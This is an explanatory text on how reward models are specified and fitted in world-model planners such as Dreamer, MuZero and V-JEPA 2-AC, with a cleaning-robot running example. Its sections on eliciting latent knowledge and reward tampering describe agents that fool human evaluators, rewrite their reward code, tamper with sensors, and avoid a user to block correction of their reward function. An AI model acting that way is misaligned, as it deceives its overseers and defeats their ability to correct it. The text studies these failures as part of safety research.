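A goal image does away with the reward model. Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC (2025), a world model for controlling robot arms, takes a picture of the desired result and converts it to a point in its feature space. The planner searches for actions whose predicted latent state lies as close as possible to that point. In effect, the reward is minus the distance:

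reward = −‖z_predicted − z_goal‖

The features stay frozen while the model learns the effects of actions, so they do not drift away from the goal.

Using a photograph as the goal works well for tasks with a visible end state, such as putting a cup on a shelf, and the user needs only a new photograph to change the goal. It works less well for the cleaning robot, because a photograph of the owner's clean kitchen also specifies where the chairs go. Suppose the dirt adds 3 units of distance from the goal and a moved chair adds 4. If the robot has time for only one job, it moves the chair, which leaves a distance of 3, instead of sweeping, which leaves 4. The robot does this even though the owner doesn't care where the chair is and would accept thousands of kitchens that differ from the photograph as clean.

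A goal image also leaves out whatever the camera doesn't show, such as the vase the robot breaks in the hall on its way. It cannot specify "keep the floor clean from now on", or how much electricity a cleaner floor is worth. A series of images can prescribe some of the route, but someone has to produce each image, and none can show a rule. Taping a photograph over the lens would also still score well, because it brings the distance to the goal image close to zero unless the features happen to register the tape.

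### When the model's categories change

All these rewards use images or features to stand in for dirt. The designer could instead try to refer to the dirt itself, in terms of a model she understands. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines what happens when she does. De Blanc calls the set of states that a model distinguishes its *ontology*. He argues that if the designer defines the utility function on the states of the agent's first ontology, a capable agent will replace that ontology when it finds a better one. The old utility function then assigns no value to the new states, and the agent cannot plan until something translates the function. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. In his example, an agent must keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which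 atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer refer to anything.

Defining utility on the agent's inputs would avoid the crisis, because the inputs stay the same whichever model the agent uses. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about changes in the world, and any input is only a proxy for those changes, which the agent may manipulate.

His main reply is that the old and new models describe the same reality, so they should be similar enough to translate between. He looks for a map φ that converts each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a second map in the other direction. If U is the old utility function, the utility of a new state s is the average of U over φ(s). An algorithm chooses the maps so that each model can stand in for the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting there and translating back should give nearly the same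 result as predicting directly in the new model. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

De Blanc tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent's model first has four positions, and then the agent learns that there are five. In the best of ten runs, the algorithm matched the old ends of the corridor to the new ones, so the agent's goal is still to stand at the right-hand end. The algorithm split the new middle position about equally between the old second and third positions. If the old utility function had given those positions 0.2 and 0.6, the new middle position would get about 0.4.

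The method covers only models with a finite number of states, and de Blanc says it is too slow for large ones. It also matches states by what they predict, which is a poor guide to their value. Suppose the cleaning robot's first model distinguishes only clean and dirty tiles, and a better model also distinguishes crumbs from jigsaw pieces. Both are small, stand out against the floor, and vanish when the robot sweeps. A good map in de Blanc's sense would therefore translate both as "dirty", and the robot would keep sweeping up the puzzle even though its new model can distinguish the pieces from crumbs.

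### The pointers problem

In the corridor, a single agent has to translate its own goal. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* considers what it would mean for an AI to pursue what a person values when the two have different models of the world.

People mostly value things they infer rather than sense directly, such as other people's happiness. In the essay's terms, human values are a function of latent variables in the human's model. People care about the actual state of those things and would not be satisfied with a pleasant but false impression. Yet the variables are defined only within the person's model and may correspond to nothing outside it. For example, someone may sincerely want ghosts to be happy. An AI that plans with the human's model inherits its mistakes, but if the AI plans with its own model, the variables the person cares about may not exist there. Someone therefore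 has to work out which features of the world, if any, a person's concepts refer to, and the essay considers this harder than the part about values.

Asking the owner doesn't solve this problem. If the robot asks her to rank pictures of possible evenings, she will mark down the ones with visible dirt, and the robot may learn that she wants dirt out of sight. If it asks her to rank its actions instead, she has to predict their effects, and she may not know what a new cleaning fluid does to the floorboards. Watching her behaviour is no better, because her choices reveal only her estimates, and nothing about things she values but cannot affect.

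The most promising reply comes from the essay itself: some concepts track patterns that any good model would find. Looking at one tree tells you something about other trees, so even an alien with a very different view of the world would find the category useful. "Crumb" and "dust" may well name patterns of this kind. "Dirt" is less clear, because a pile of soil is dirt on the kitchen floor but not in a flowerpot, and whether it counts as dirt depends on the owner. The robot's model may contain every fact about the soil and still lack the owner's category.

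### Eliciting latent knowledge

If the model contains the facts, the designer might train it to report them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this idea for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One learned model predicts what the camera will show, given camera images and a possible sequence of actions. A second model predicts how people would rate that video, and a search looks for actions with a high predicted rating. Some of the actions it finds may protect the diamond, but others may swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera.

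The argument begins with the claim that the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it could not have predicted the video correctly. The designer therefore adds a *reporter*, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply correct answers for training only in situations they understand. At least two reporters would fit those answers perfectly:

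- The *direct translator* looks up the diamond's position in the predictor's internal state and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

A direct translator and a human simulator disagree only when the video would fool a person, and the designer has no reliable answers to train on in those cases. Both therefore have the same training loss, and training may produce either. If people sometimes label an easy case wrongly, the human simulator even has the lower loss, because it reproduces their mistakes. Suppose the cleaning robot has pushed the dirt under the sofa, and its reward depends on whether a reporter calls the floor clean. A direct translator would answer no, but a human simulator would answer yes, and the robot would again be rewarded for a floor that only looks clean on video.

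Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible at first sight that training may naturally find direct translation, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on, but they want a method that works even in the worst case. Installing more cameras also seems sensible to them, but it may fail against sophisticated plans, and the designer has to keep adding sensors to keep up with her own system.

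One outside proposal to the center was to favour reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could get around this by using the internal state as a random seed to pick a possible situation that fits the video. Its answers would vary a great deal without revealing what happened to the diamond. A follow-up, the center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, tries to distinguish cases where the model predicts that the diamond will really stay from cases where it predicts that someone will make it look that way. This would be enough for many purposes, since an owner who learns that the video is unreliable can reject the plan without understanding how it works.

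### Reward tampering

Even a reward function that refers to the right things runs on a computer, which the agent may be able to access. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *reward tampering* for improper influence on the process that produces the reward, excluding ordinary loopholes such as facing the wall. An agent in the delusion box tampers with the reward function's inputs. An agent can also tamper with the function itself by rewriting its code or interfering with the feedback that updates it. Some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a special sequence of moves, so a capable game-playing agent could in principle set its own score.

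Suppose the cleaning robot can write to the file that contains its reward function. Over the next ten steps it could keep 8 tiles clean, or it could change the file so that each tile earns a million points and leave the floor with 4 clean tiles. If it scores each future step with the function that will be in the file by then, changing the file is far better. Everitt and colleagues analyse a remedy that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent scores every predicted state with the reward function it has now. If Θ_t stands for the function in force at time t and the agent is planning at time k, it maximises

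Σ R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

The current function assigns 80 to sweeping and 40 to changing the file, so the robot sweeps. Similarly, Hibbard proves that an agent will not replace its current utility function if it judges every change to itself by that function, changes itself only for a strict gain, and has an environment that cannot read or alter its program.

A planner with a learned reward model does not necessarily follow this rule, even though it applies the same network to every predicted state. The network learned from rewards that the robot actually received, so if the data include a changed file followed by a million points, it can learn to predict the million. To get the protection, the designer has to score the predicted floor with the original reward function. This does not protect the function's inputs, so a function that reads images will still give the taped lens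 10 points.

Designating the reward function as immutable does not guarantee that it will stay unchanged. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, an essay that defends a changed version of LeCun's design against Byrnes's criticism, concedes that a robot able to tamper with itself could alter even the cost module that the design treats as immutable.

Owners also change reward functions to correct them, which raises the question of how an agent that judges plans by its present function should treat such corrections. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that contains rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, the reward function changes to the correct one. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1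 and +1.

| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| It scores future states with whatever function will then be in force | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| It uses the present function and allows for the way a new function would change its later actions | Avoids the user and the special tiles, and collects rocks |
| It uses the present function and plans as if that function would guide all its later actions | Leaves the tiles alone, does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds |

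The agent that collects rocks protects a mistaken reward function because, judged by that function, a correction would make its future self work towards the wrong goal. An agent that ignores this effect accepts the correction, but it also doesn't try to protect a good reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether accidents or uncorrected mistakes worry her more.

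The guarantees also assume that the reward function does not directly affect the rest of the world, and that it scores states of the world without regard to later versions of itself. The first assumption fails if people or other machines can read the function, since an agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

Alternatively, the agent can learn the intended reward by treating the user's feedback as evidence, much as in inverse reward design. The agent then gains nothing by falsifying the feedback, but it may seek more of it. Everitt and colleagues mention the case of an agent that forcibly interrogates its user. The designer must also specify how the feedback depends on what the user wants, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so cannot learn this relationship from data. If the designer gets it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction.

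Another version avoids that specification by having the agent predict which reward function the user would have ended up with if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and then maximise that function. For the cleaning robot, the harmless policy might be to stay on its charger. But an owner whose robot never leaves the charger has no reason to tell it about jigsaw puzzles. If the real robot sweeps one up and she corrects it, it may ignore her, because she would never have made the correction under the harmless policy.

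## How reward and dynamics models are fitted together

A planner needs predictions of both states and rewards, and engineers can train the two predictors separately or together. When the predictors share a latent state, the training losses determine what information that state contains. If the latent state doesn't represent a crumb, for example, the crumb cannot lower the predicted reward, however carefully the designer defined the reward.

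### Separate models

The simplest design uses two networks that have only their training data in common. Suppose the cleaning robot's state s is a short list of readings, such as its position, its charge and the amount of dust in each room. For each stored step, with action a, reward r and next state s′, the engineers train a dynamics model f and a reward model R on two separate losses:

dynamics loss = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖²

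reward loss = (R(s, a) − r)²

If the owner decides that noise matters more than she thought, the designer can refit the reward model R and leave the dynamics model f alone. Mistakes in the reward data also cannot affect the robot's predictions of where it will go. But the dynamics loss doesn't weight errors by how much they matter for the task. A two-centimetre error in the predicted position adds the same amount to the loss in the middle of a room as at the top of the stairs.

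Separate reward and dynamics models suit inputs that are short lists of readings. With camera images, two separate networks would each have to learn from scratch what dirt looks like. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *HarmonyDream*, favour a shared representation for images, so that what the network learns from predicting them can also help it predict rewards.

### One latent model for images, rewards and transitions

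Dreamer agents train one latent model on everything at once. The third version, DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe, works through each stored sequence step by step:

1. A memory vector h is updated from its previous value, the previous latent features z and the last action.
2. An encoder combines h with the new image to produce the new latent features z.
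3. A dynamics predictor guesses z from h alone, without the image.
4. Three more networks use h and z to predict the image, the reward and whether the episode continues.

The total loss has three parts:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

The prediction loss L_pred is high when the networks in step 4 give a low probability to the image, reward or continuation that actually occurred. The other two parts, L_dyn and L_rep, measure how far the guess in step 3 is from the encoder's output. L_dyn adjusts the dynamics predictor to match the encoder, and L_rep adjusts the encoder to make its output easier to predict.

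The encoder could make its output perfectly predictable by giving every image the same latent features, but those features would be useless for planning. Predicting the image discourages this, because identical features cannot reproduce different images. Hafner and colleagues also switch off L_dyn and L_rep whenever they fall below a small threshold, so that training concentrates on the prediction loss.

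The policy learns only from imagined rollouts of 16 steps, and a value network estimates the rewards after that. The discount factor is 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. If the reward were the same at every step, the first 16 steps would make up less than 5% of the return, and the value network would estimate the rest. Since the value network also learns largely from predicted rewards, an error in the reward predictor can affect the policy both directly and through the value estimates.

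DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks. In 2023 it became the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a hand-designed sequence of easier tasks.

### Encoding rewards of different sizes

One game may give a point for each success and another may give thousands. With a squared loss, a network that predicts 0 for a reward of 8,000 receives a correction a thousand times as large as for a reward of 8, which can make training diverge. DreamerV3 therefore compresses large numbers with a function called *symlog*:

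symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

The *symlog* function turns a reward of 1 into 0.69, 8 into 2.20, and 8,000 into 8.99. Negative rewards keep their sign. Its inverse, *symexp*, turns a prediction back into an ordinary reward.

Compression alone biases the predicted reward when rewards are random. Suppose an action earns 100 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so its average reward is 10. A network trained with squared error on the compressed rewards will learn their average, which is 0.1 × ln(101) ≈ 0.46. Converting this back gives a reward of only 0.59, so a planner would badly undervalue the action.

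DreamerV3 avoids this by spreading probability over a fixed set of possible rewards, called bins. The bins are close together near zero and far apart for large rewards. Suppose, for simplicity, that they lie at symexp(−20), symexp(−19) and so on up to symexp(20). A reward of 8 falls between symexp(2) ≈ 6.39 and symexp(3) ≈ 19.09. The training target divides a probability of 1 between these two bins, with more for the nearer one:

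- weight on 19.09: (8 − 6.39)/(19.09 − 6.39) ≈ 0.127
- weight on 6.39: 1 − 0.127 = 0.873

The weighted average, 0.873 × 6.39 + 0.127 × 19.09, is 8 again. This is called a *two-hot* encoding because only two entries are nonzero. The loss is −(0.873 ln p₁ + 0.127 ln p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the network gives to the two bins. The loss contains no reward values, so large rewards no longer cause large corrections.

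The bins also solve the problem with random rewards. For the action that earns 100 points one time in ten, the best prediction puts 90% of the probability on zero and about 5% on each of the two bins around 100, at 53.6 and 147.4. The prediction then averages 10, which is the action's true average reward.

However, the highest bin in this example is at about 485 million, so giving it a probability of one in a hundred million adds almost 5 points to the predicted reward. Hafner and colleagues found that randomly initialised reward predictors could output large rewards and delay learning, so they start the output weights at zero. All bins then have equal probability, and the positive and negative bins cancel to give a predicted reward of zero.

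### Why images crowd out the reward

A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers to predict, while the reward is a single number. Suppose the reward depends only on a crumb that covers four pixels, or 12 of those numbers. If the latent state leaves out the crumb, the image loss hardly changes. A curtain moving in the breeze may fill a quarter of the image, so predicting the curtain reduces this loss far more.

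Ma and colleagues measured this imbalance in DreamerV2, the previous version, on simulated robot-arm tasks. The reward loss was about a hundredth of the image loss. When they multiplied the reward loss by 10 or 100, the agents learned considerably faster.

To find out why, they trained models on the same stored data with different reward weights. In one example, the arm tried to lift a lever and failed. The model with the standard weight had learned a false link between the movements of the arm and the lever, so it predicted both the lever's movement and the reward wrongly. The model trained with a reward weight of 100 predicted both correctly. This kind of error is hard to notice from the model's predictions alone, because the predicted reward matches the predicted lever movement, and the error shows only when they are compared with what the real lever did.

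In the same experiments, agents whose models were trained without the image loss did worse, and their results varied widely between runs. When Hafner and colleagues prevented different losses from shaping DreamerV3's latent state, they similarly found that performance depended mostly on image reconstruction and much less on predicting rewards and values. The model therefore seems to learn mostly from images, but it also needs a stronger reward signal when the important objects are small.

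HarmonyDream adjusts the weights automatically. For each loss L_i (image, reward and dynamics), it learns a positive number σ_i along with the rest of the model and minimises

Σ [L_i/σ_i + ln(1 + σ_i)]

A larger σ_i reduces the first term but increases the second, so the best value depends on the size of the loss. If the image loss is 100 and the reward loss is 1, the best values of σ are about 101 and 1.62. The scaled losses are then 0.99 and 0.62, so the ratio between them falls from 100 to about 1.6. The 1 inside the logarithm keeps tiny losses from getting enormous weights. For example, a reward loss of 0.0001 gets a weight of about 100 instead of 10,000.

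In the 2024 experiments, this change raised success rates or scores on robot tasks by 10 to 69 percentage points. HarmonyDream succeeded more than 75% of the time at pushing an object and more than 90% of the time at an assembly task, while DreamerV2 learned neither task. With HarmonyDream added, DreamerV3 reached 136.5% of the mean human score on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each, then a record for methods without lookahead search. The gains were marginal in environments with clear images and prominent objects.

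Losses of equal size are not necessarily equally important. Ma and colleagues say they developed the method mainly from observation and intuition. Weighting the reward loss more heavily also ties the latent state more closely to the specified reward. If a robot earns points only for floors without visible dirt, a higher weight may help its model represent visible dirt better, but the model still gains little by tracking dirt under the sofa.

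### Why rare rewards go missing

Even with suitable weights, a reward predictor can miss rewards that occur only once in hundreds of steps. In *DreamSmooth*, Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023) found this in DreamerV3 agents. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to complete a series of tasks at a desk and received 300 points for each. The reward model did not reliably detect that the second task was complete, and the agent learned only the first. In another test, the reward model missed rewards for dumping rocks into a truck, and the agent often dropped the rocks beside it.

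Camera images often do not show the exact moment when an object touches the bottom of a bin. Lee and colleagues argue that squared error then discourages the network from predicting the reward at all. If the network predicts a 300-point reward one step late, it is wrong by 300 on two steps, for a loss of 2 × 300² = 180,000. If it always predicts zero, the loss is only 90,000. If the reward is equally likely to arrive on any of five steps, the network could hedge by predicting 60 on each, but the loss would be 72,000, only a fifth lower than if it always predicted zero.

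Squared error cannot be the whole explanation, because DreamerV3 had the same difficulty with a two-hot loss. The rarity of some rewards also matters. When Lee and colleagues made sure that half the sampled training sequences contained a rare reward, the agent learned faster, although still more slowly than with their own remedy. Using a larger reward network made almost no difference.

Their remedy is to spread each reward over neighbouring steps before training:

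r̃_t = Σ f_i × r_{t+i}, where the weights f_i add up to 1

Spreading 300 points evenly over nine steps, for example, gives 33.3 points per step. If the network predicts the whole block one step late, its total squared error is now 2 × 33.3² ≈ 2,222, much less than the 9 × 33.3² ≈ 10,000 it would get by predicting zero throughout.

Smoothing improved learning on the desk tasks, the rock task and a task where a robot hand turns a block. It also helped two other algorithms learn the block task. It made little difference on common benchmarks where rewards were easy to predict. Most of these comparisons used only three runs per method, so small differences are unreliable.

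In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, smoothing improved reward prediction for 15 of 19 achievements, but the agents that spread rewards both forwards and backwards in time did worse than ordinary DreamerV3. When a reward is spread to earlier steps, the model has to predict it before the agent has earned it, and may predict rewards that never arrive. Lee and colleagues tested this explanation by spreading rewards in only one direction. Spreading them only to later steps worked best, followed by spreading them in both directions, then only to earlier steps.

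Spreading rewards to later steps also has a theoretical advantage. If the state includes the recent history, it is a form of potential-based shaping, so it leaves the best policy unchanged. Spreading rewards to earlier steps makes the reward at one step depend on what the policy will do next. Lee and colleagues prove that any smoothing preserves the discounted total reward along a completed run if the weights correct for discounting. The proof covers the smoothed rewards themselves, not a network's predictions of them, which can still be wrong.

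Another way to reduce the damage is to rely less on predicted rewards. The DreamerV3 version that Lee and colleagues describe trained its value network only on rewards from the reward model. Hafner and colleagues add a loss, with a weight of 0.3, that trains the value network on rewards from stored real experience. They included it for environments where rewards are hard to predict.

### Predicting only what the search needs

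MuZero removes the imbalance between images and rewards by not predicting images. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) train three functions together. The first turns recent observations into a latent state. The second takes a latent state and an action, and returns the next latent state and a reward. The third takes a latent state and returns a policy and a value estimate.

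For training, the engineers take a stretch of stored play, convert its first position into a latent state and run the model forward for five steps with the actions that the agent really took. They add up three errors for each position:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error)

A further small term discourages large network weights. The target for the reward is the reward that the agent received. The target for the policy comes from the tree search, which visits promising moves more often. In Atari games, the value target adds the next n real rewards to the search's estimate ν of what follows:

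z = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r_n + γⁿν

In board games, the reward is the final result. Only the last move earns it, so the value and policy targets provide most of the information for training.

MuZero's loss does not compare the latent state with the board or the screen. The model can therefore ignore irrelevant details, such as a moving curtain, without penalty, but engineers may be unable to reconstruct the position from the latent state. MuZero still matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had access to the rules, at Go, chess and shogi.

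### Value equivalence

Researchers call a model *value equivalent* if it gives the right values for a chosen set of policies, even if it predicts the wrong states. The exact definition uses the Bellman operator T_π, which adds one step of reward to an estimate v of the value that follows:

(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

The policy π chooses the action, and the real environment determines the reward r and next state s′. Let T̃_π be the same operator with the learned model in place of the environment. Following earlier work, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, define *order-k value equivalence* for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V:

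T̃_πᵏ v = T_πᵏ v for every π in Π and every v in V

In other words, k steps of reward followed by the estimate v must have the same expected total in the model as in the environment. As k grows, discounting removes the influence of v, and the condition becomes *proper value equivalence*, which requires the model to give every policy in Π its true value in every state. The weakest condition of this kind that guarantees optimal planning is the one where Π contains all deterministic policies.

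Value equivalence lets a model use its limited capacity for whatever affects the score. However, MuZero learns only from the policy that collected its data. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves, under a smoothness assumption and with ideal value targets, that minimising a variant of MuZero's loss also minimises a proper value equivalence loss, but only for that policy.

Suppose a kitchen door leads to the hall, but the learned model predicts that it leads to the bathroom. Sweeping earns 5 points in either room, and the robot has always swept after going through the door, so the model gives the correct values for policies that sweep there. But mopping earns 10 points on the bathroom tiles and −20 on the wooden floor in the hall. If the robot considers both sweeping and mopping when it plans, it will go through the door and mop because the model predicts 10 points, and the mopping will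 damage the floor.

Changing the reward can expose the same error. If the owner raises the reward for sweeping the hall to 10, the model still predicts 5 behind the door. Engineers can reuse a world model with new rewards only if its latent state records what those rewards depend on. Training the model to predict images as well encourages its latent state to distinguish the hall from the bathroom, but training it only on the old rewards and values may not.

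He and colleagues tested MuZero on two simple control problems, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and on the Atari game Breakout. They trained 20 or 30 agents on each. The learned models predicted values accurately over very short horizons, but their errors grew with the number of steps, even for the policy that collected the data. The errors were also larger for action sequences that this policy was less likely to choose. In the two control problems, models from early in training predicted values very inaccurately for the better policies that the same agents learned later.

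This matters for planning because a search can find a better policy only if the model predicts that it is better. He and colleagues ran searches without the learned policy that normally guides them, and estimated values from random rollouts in the model instead of with the value network. These searches failed completely in the landing problem and in Breakout, and did much worse with the learned model than with the true one when balancing the pole. The learned policy had kept the search closer to familiar actions, for which the model was more accurate.

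The unguided search is harder than anything MuZero does in normal use, and the complete agents benefited from planning throughout training. Results also depend on the game. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's learned model supported searches up to a hundred times longer than those used in training and matched a perfect simulator. In Atari games, longer searches helped only slightly and stopped helping after about 100 simulated continuations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari models were less accurate.

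### Training without image reconstruction

Some models fall between Dreamer and MuZero and learn from images without reconstructing them. *MuDreamer* (2024), for example, adapts DreamerV3 to train its world model this way. Reconstruction forces the latent state to carry all the information in an image, including details irrelevant to the task, such as a curtain. Without reconstruction, the model can leave those details out, but it needs other losses to keep it from giving every image the same latent features.

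Reward prediction can serve this purpose, though only for differences that affect the reward. Ma and colleagues note that methods without reconstruction typically use hand-chosen reward weights of 100 or 1,000. DreamerPro, which predicts the group an image belongs to instead of its pixels, uses 1,000. HarmonyDream's automatic weights did better on average. TD-MPC, which learns from rewards and values without modelling images, learned slowly on the three robot-arm tasks where Ma and colleagues compared it with HarmonyDream.

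V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot-arm model that plans towards goal images, uses frozen image features, so its dynamics model cannot reduce its prediction error by making the features of every image identical. But the planner can use only the information in those features. If they omit crumbs, for example, even a better reward model fitted to them cannot detect crumbs.

Some world models still use image reconstruction. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes DreamerV3, which has an image decoder, as a representative latent world model.

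### Reward heads on a pretrained video model

Dreamer 4 separates learning about the world from learning about rewards. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes how it was trained in three phases on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play.

In the first phase, an encoder learns to compress video frames by reconstructing images with parts missing. The engineers then freeze it and train a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. This phase needs no rewards and few recorded actions. With actions for 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model's predictions scored 85% as high as those of a model that had all the actions on one measure of image similarity, and equally high on another.

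The second phase adds small networks, called heads, that predict actions and rewards. The reward head uses the transformer's output h_t to predict the current reward and the next eight:

reward loss = −Σ ln p(r_{t+n} | h_t), for n = 0 to 8

The rewards cover 20 tasks and come from events already marked in the recordings, such as obtaining an item. The heads receive information about the current task, but the video predictions don't use it. Otherwise, the model could learn that a player assigned to find iron usually finds it, and then predict iron whatever the player does.

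The choice of training data creates a similar risk. Half the sequences in this phase show a player completing one of the tasks, which gives the reward head more successes to learn from. Suppose digging finds ore 10% of the time in ordinary play and every time in the sequences selected for success. A dynamics model trained on an equal mixture of the two would predict success 55% of the time. Hafner and colleagues therefore train video prediction only on ordinary sequences, to avoid what they call "optimistic generations".

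In the third phase, the policy and value heads learn from imagined rollouts scored by the reward head. The transformer stays frozen so that the features the reward head takes as input keep the same meaning. Hafner and colleagues report that training the whole transformer in this phase brings small gains, but the dynamics and reward losses must then stay in use to keep the dynamics model and reward head working.

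Dreamer 4 never played the real game during training. In 1,000 one-hour test episodes, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent based on Google's Gemma 3 that learned only by imitation made the pickaxe in 11%. Imagined practice also improved on Dreamer 4's own imitation policy, especially for harder items, so the learned rewards were accurate enough to be useful. But the video model's inventory screens were sometimes unclear, and items in them could change over time. The reward head had to score these screens during imagined practice, although it had learned from recordings of the real game, where items do not change by themselves.

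## Fitting the reward model to human judgements

Dreamer 4's reward head had marked events to learn from because Minecraft registers when a player obtains an item, but nothing in a house registers when the floor is clean enough for its owner. If the designer also can't write a rule that scores the floor, the reward model has to learn from people's judgements instead of measured rewards. People often recognise good behaviour that they could not define or demonstrate, but they give few judgements, make mistakes, and can judge only what they see.

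### Learning from comparisons

Most people would struggle to say whether two seconds of a robot's sweeping deserved a 6 or a 7. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also call the clips equal or say they could not compare them. The researchers left the pairs that people could not compare out of the training data.

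To learn from these answers, the reward model needs a theory of how people choose. The *Bradley–Terry model* assumes that the choice depends on the difference between the total rewards of the two clips. If R_A and R_B are the sums of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clips A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives a total of 5 to a clip in which the cleaning robot sweeps up crumbs and 3 to a clip in which it drives past them. The difference is 2, so the model predicts a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88 that the owner will prefer the sweeping clip. Equal totals would give 0.5. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

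The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the owner's choice. If she prefers the sweeping, the loss is −ln 0.88 ≈ 0.13. If she prefers the other clip, the loss is about 2.13, and training moves the two totals closer together. Nobody labels the individual steps, so the network has to learn from many comparisons which moments led to her preference.

People sometimes press the wrong button no matter how different the clips are. If the clips' predicted rewards differ by 10, a single wrong answer would add about 10 to the loss and distort the reward model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of either answer then stays between 5% and 95%, so no answer can add more than about 3 to the loss.

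Three processes run side by side during training:

1. The policy acts, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts it towards higher predicted reward.
2. The software picks pairs of clips from this behaviour and sends them to a person.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

People keep seeing clips of what the current policy does. If the policy finds a way to score well without doing the task, they can notice this and rate those clips lower. Christiano and colleagues found that this continuing feedback kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

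"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes fitting a reward model to people's choices between pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and between 30 minutes and five hours of human time was enough for agents to learn most of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games tested. Agents also learned new behaviours, such as a backflip, from about an hour of feedback. The software chose the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

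### Different rewards that fit the same answers

Adding one point to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so it changes none of the predicted answers. If the robot works forever, the extra point doesn't matter because every policy gains equally. If the robot can end its run by returning to the charger, the extra point may make it stay out longer. Comparing clips of different lengths would reveal the extra point.

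*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what each kind of data leaves unknown about the reward function, even in unlimited amounts.

| What the robot learns from | What stays unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally | Everything except which actions are optimal |
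| Demonstrations by someone who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Potential-based shaping, and how an action's expected reward divides among its possible results |
| Comparisons of whole runs, with mistakes of the Bradley–Terry kind | Potential-based shaping that treats all starting states alike |
| Comparisons of clips of any length, with mistakes of the Bradley–Terry kind | Nothing |
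| Comparisons of clips without mistakes | The scale of the reward and, in some environments, the relative size of the gaps between rewards |

In every row, the reward for events that cannot happen in the training environment also stays unknown.

People who sometimes pick the worse of two clips can reveal more than people who never do, because the frequency of their mistakes can show how far apart the two rewards are. Suppose each clip shows one of three results: a dirty kitchen worth 0, a clean kitchen worth 1, or a clean kitchen and hall. Somebody who always picks the better clip gives the same answers whether the third result is worth 1.5 or 10. The robot needs to know which when it chooses between a plan that is sure to clean the kitchen and one that has an even chance of cleaning both rooms or neither. The safe plan is worth 1, while the risky plan is worth 0.75 on average in the first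 case and 5 in the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer the third result to the second about 62% of the time if it is worth 1.5, and almost always if it is worth 10. But the robot can infer the gap from these percentages only if people make mistakes in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and if it sees the same comparison many times.

Most of the other gaps in the table are harmless as long as the robot works in the environment where it learned the reward. They can become serious when the dynamics change. Suppose a demonstrator carries a bucket across a kitchen where it spills 10% of the time. She would rather carry it than do nothing, which is worth 0. Two very different rewards explain her behaviour equally well:

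| | Dry crossing | Spill | Average if 10% spill | Average if 50% spill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | −8 | 1 | −3 |
| Wrong reward | 0 | 10 | 1 | 5 |

Her choices depend on the average, which is 1 either way, so no number of demonstrations in that kitchen can distinguish the two rewards. In a house with slippery tiles where half the buckets spill, a robot with the true reward would leave the bucket alone, while one with the wrong reward would carry it back and forth as often as possible.

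Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. A reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can give an action any expected reward at all wherever the new dynamics differ from the old. The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state, as the reward for a spill does here.

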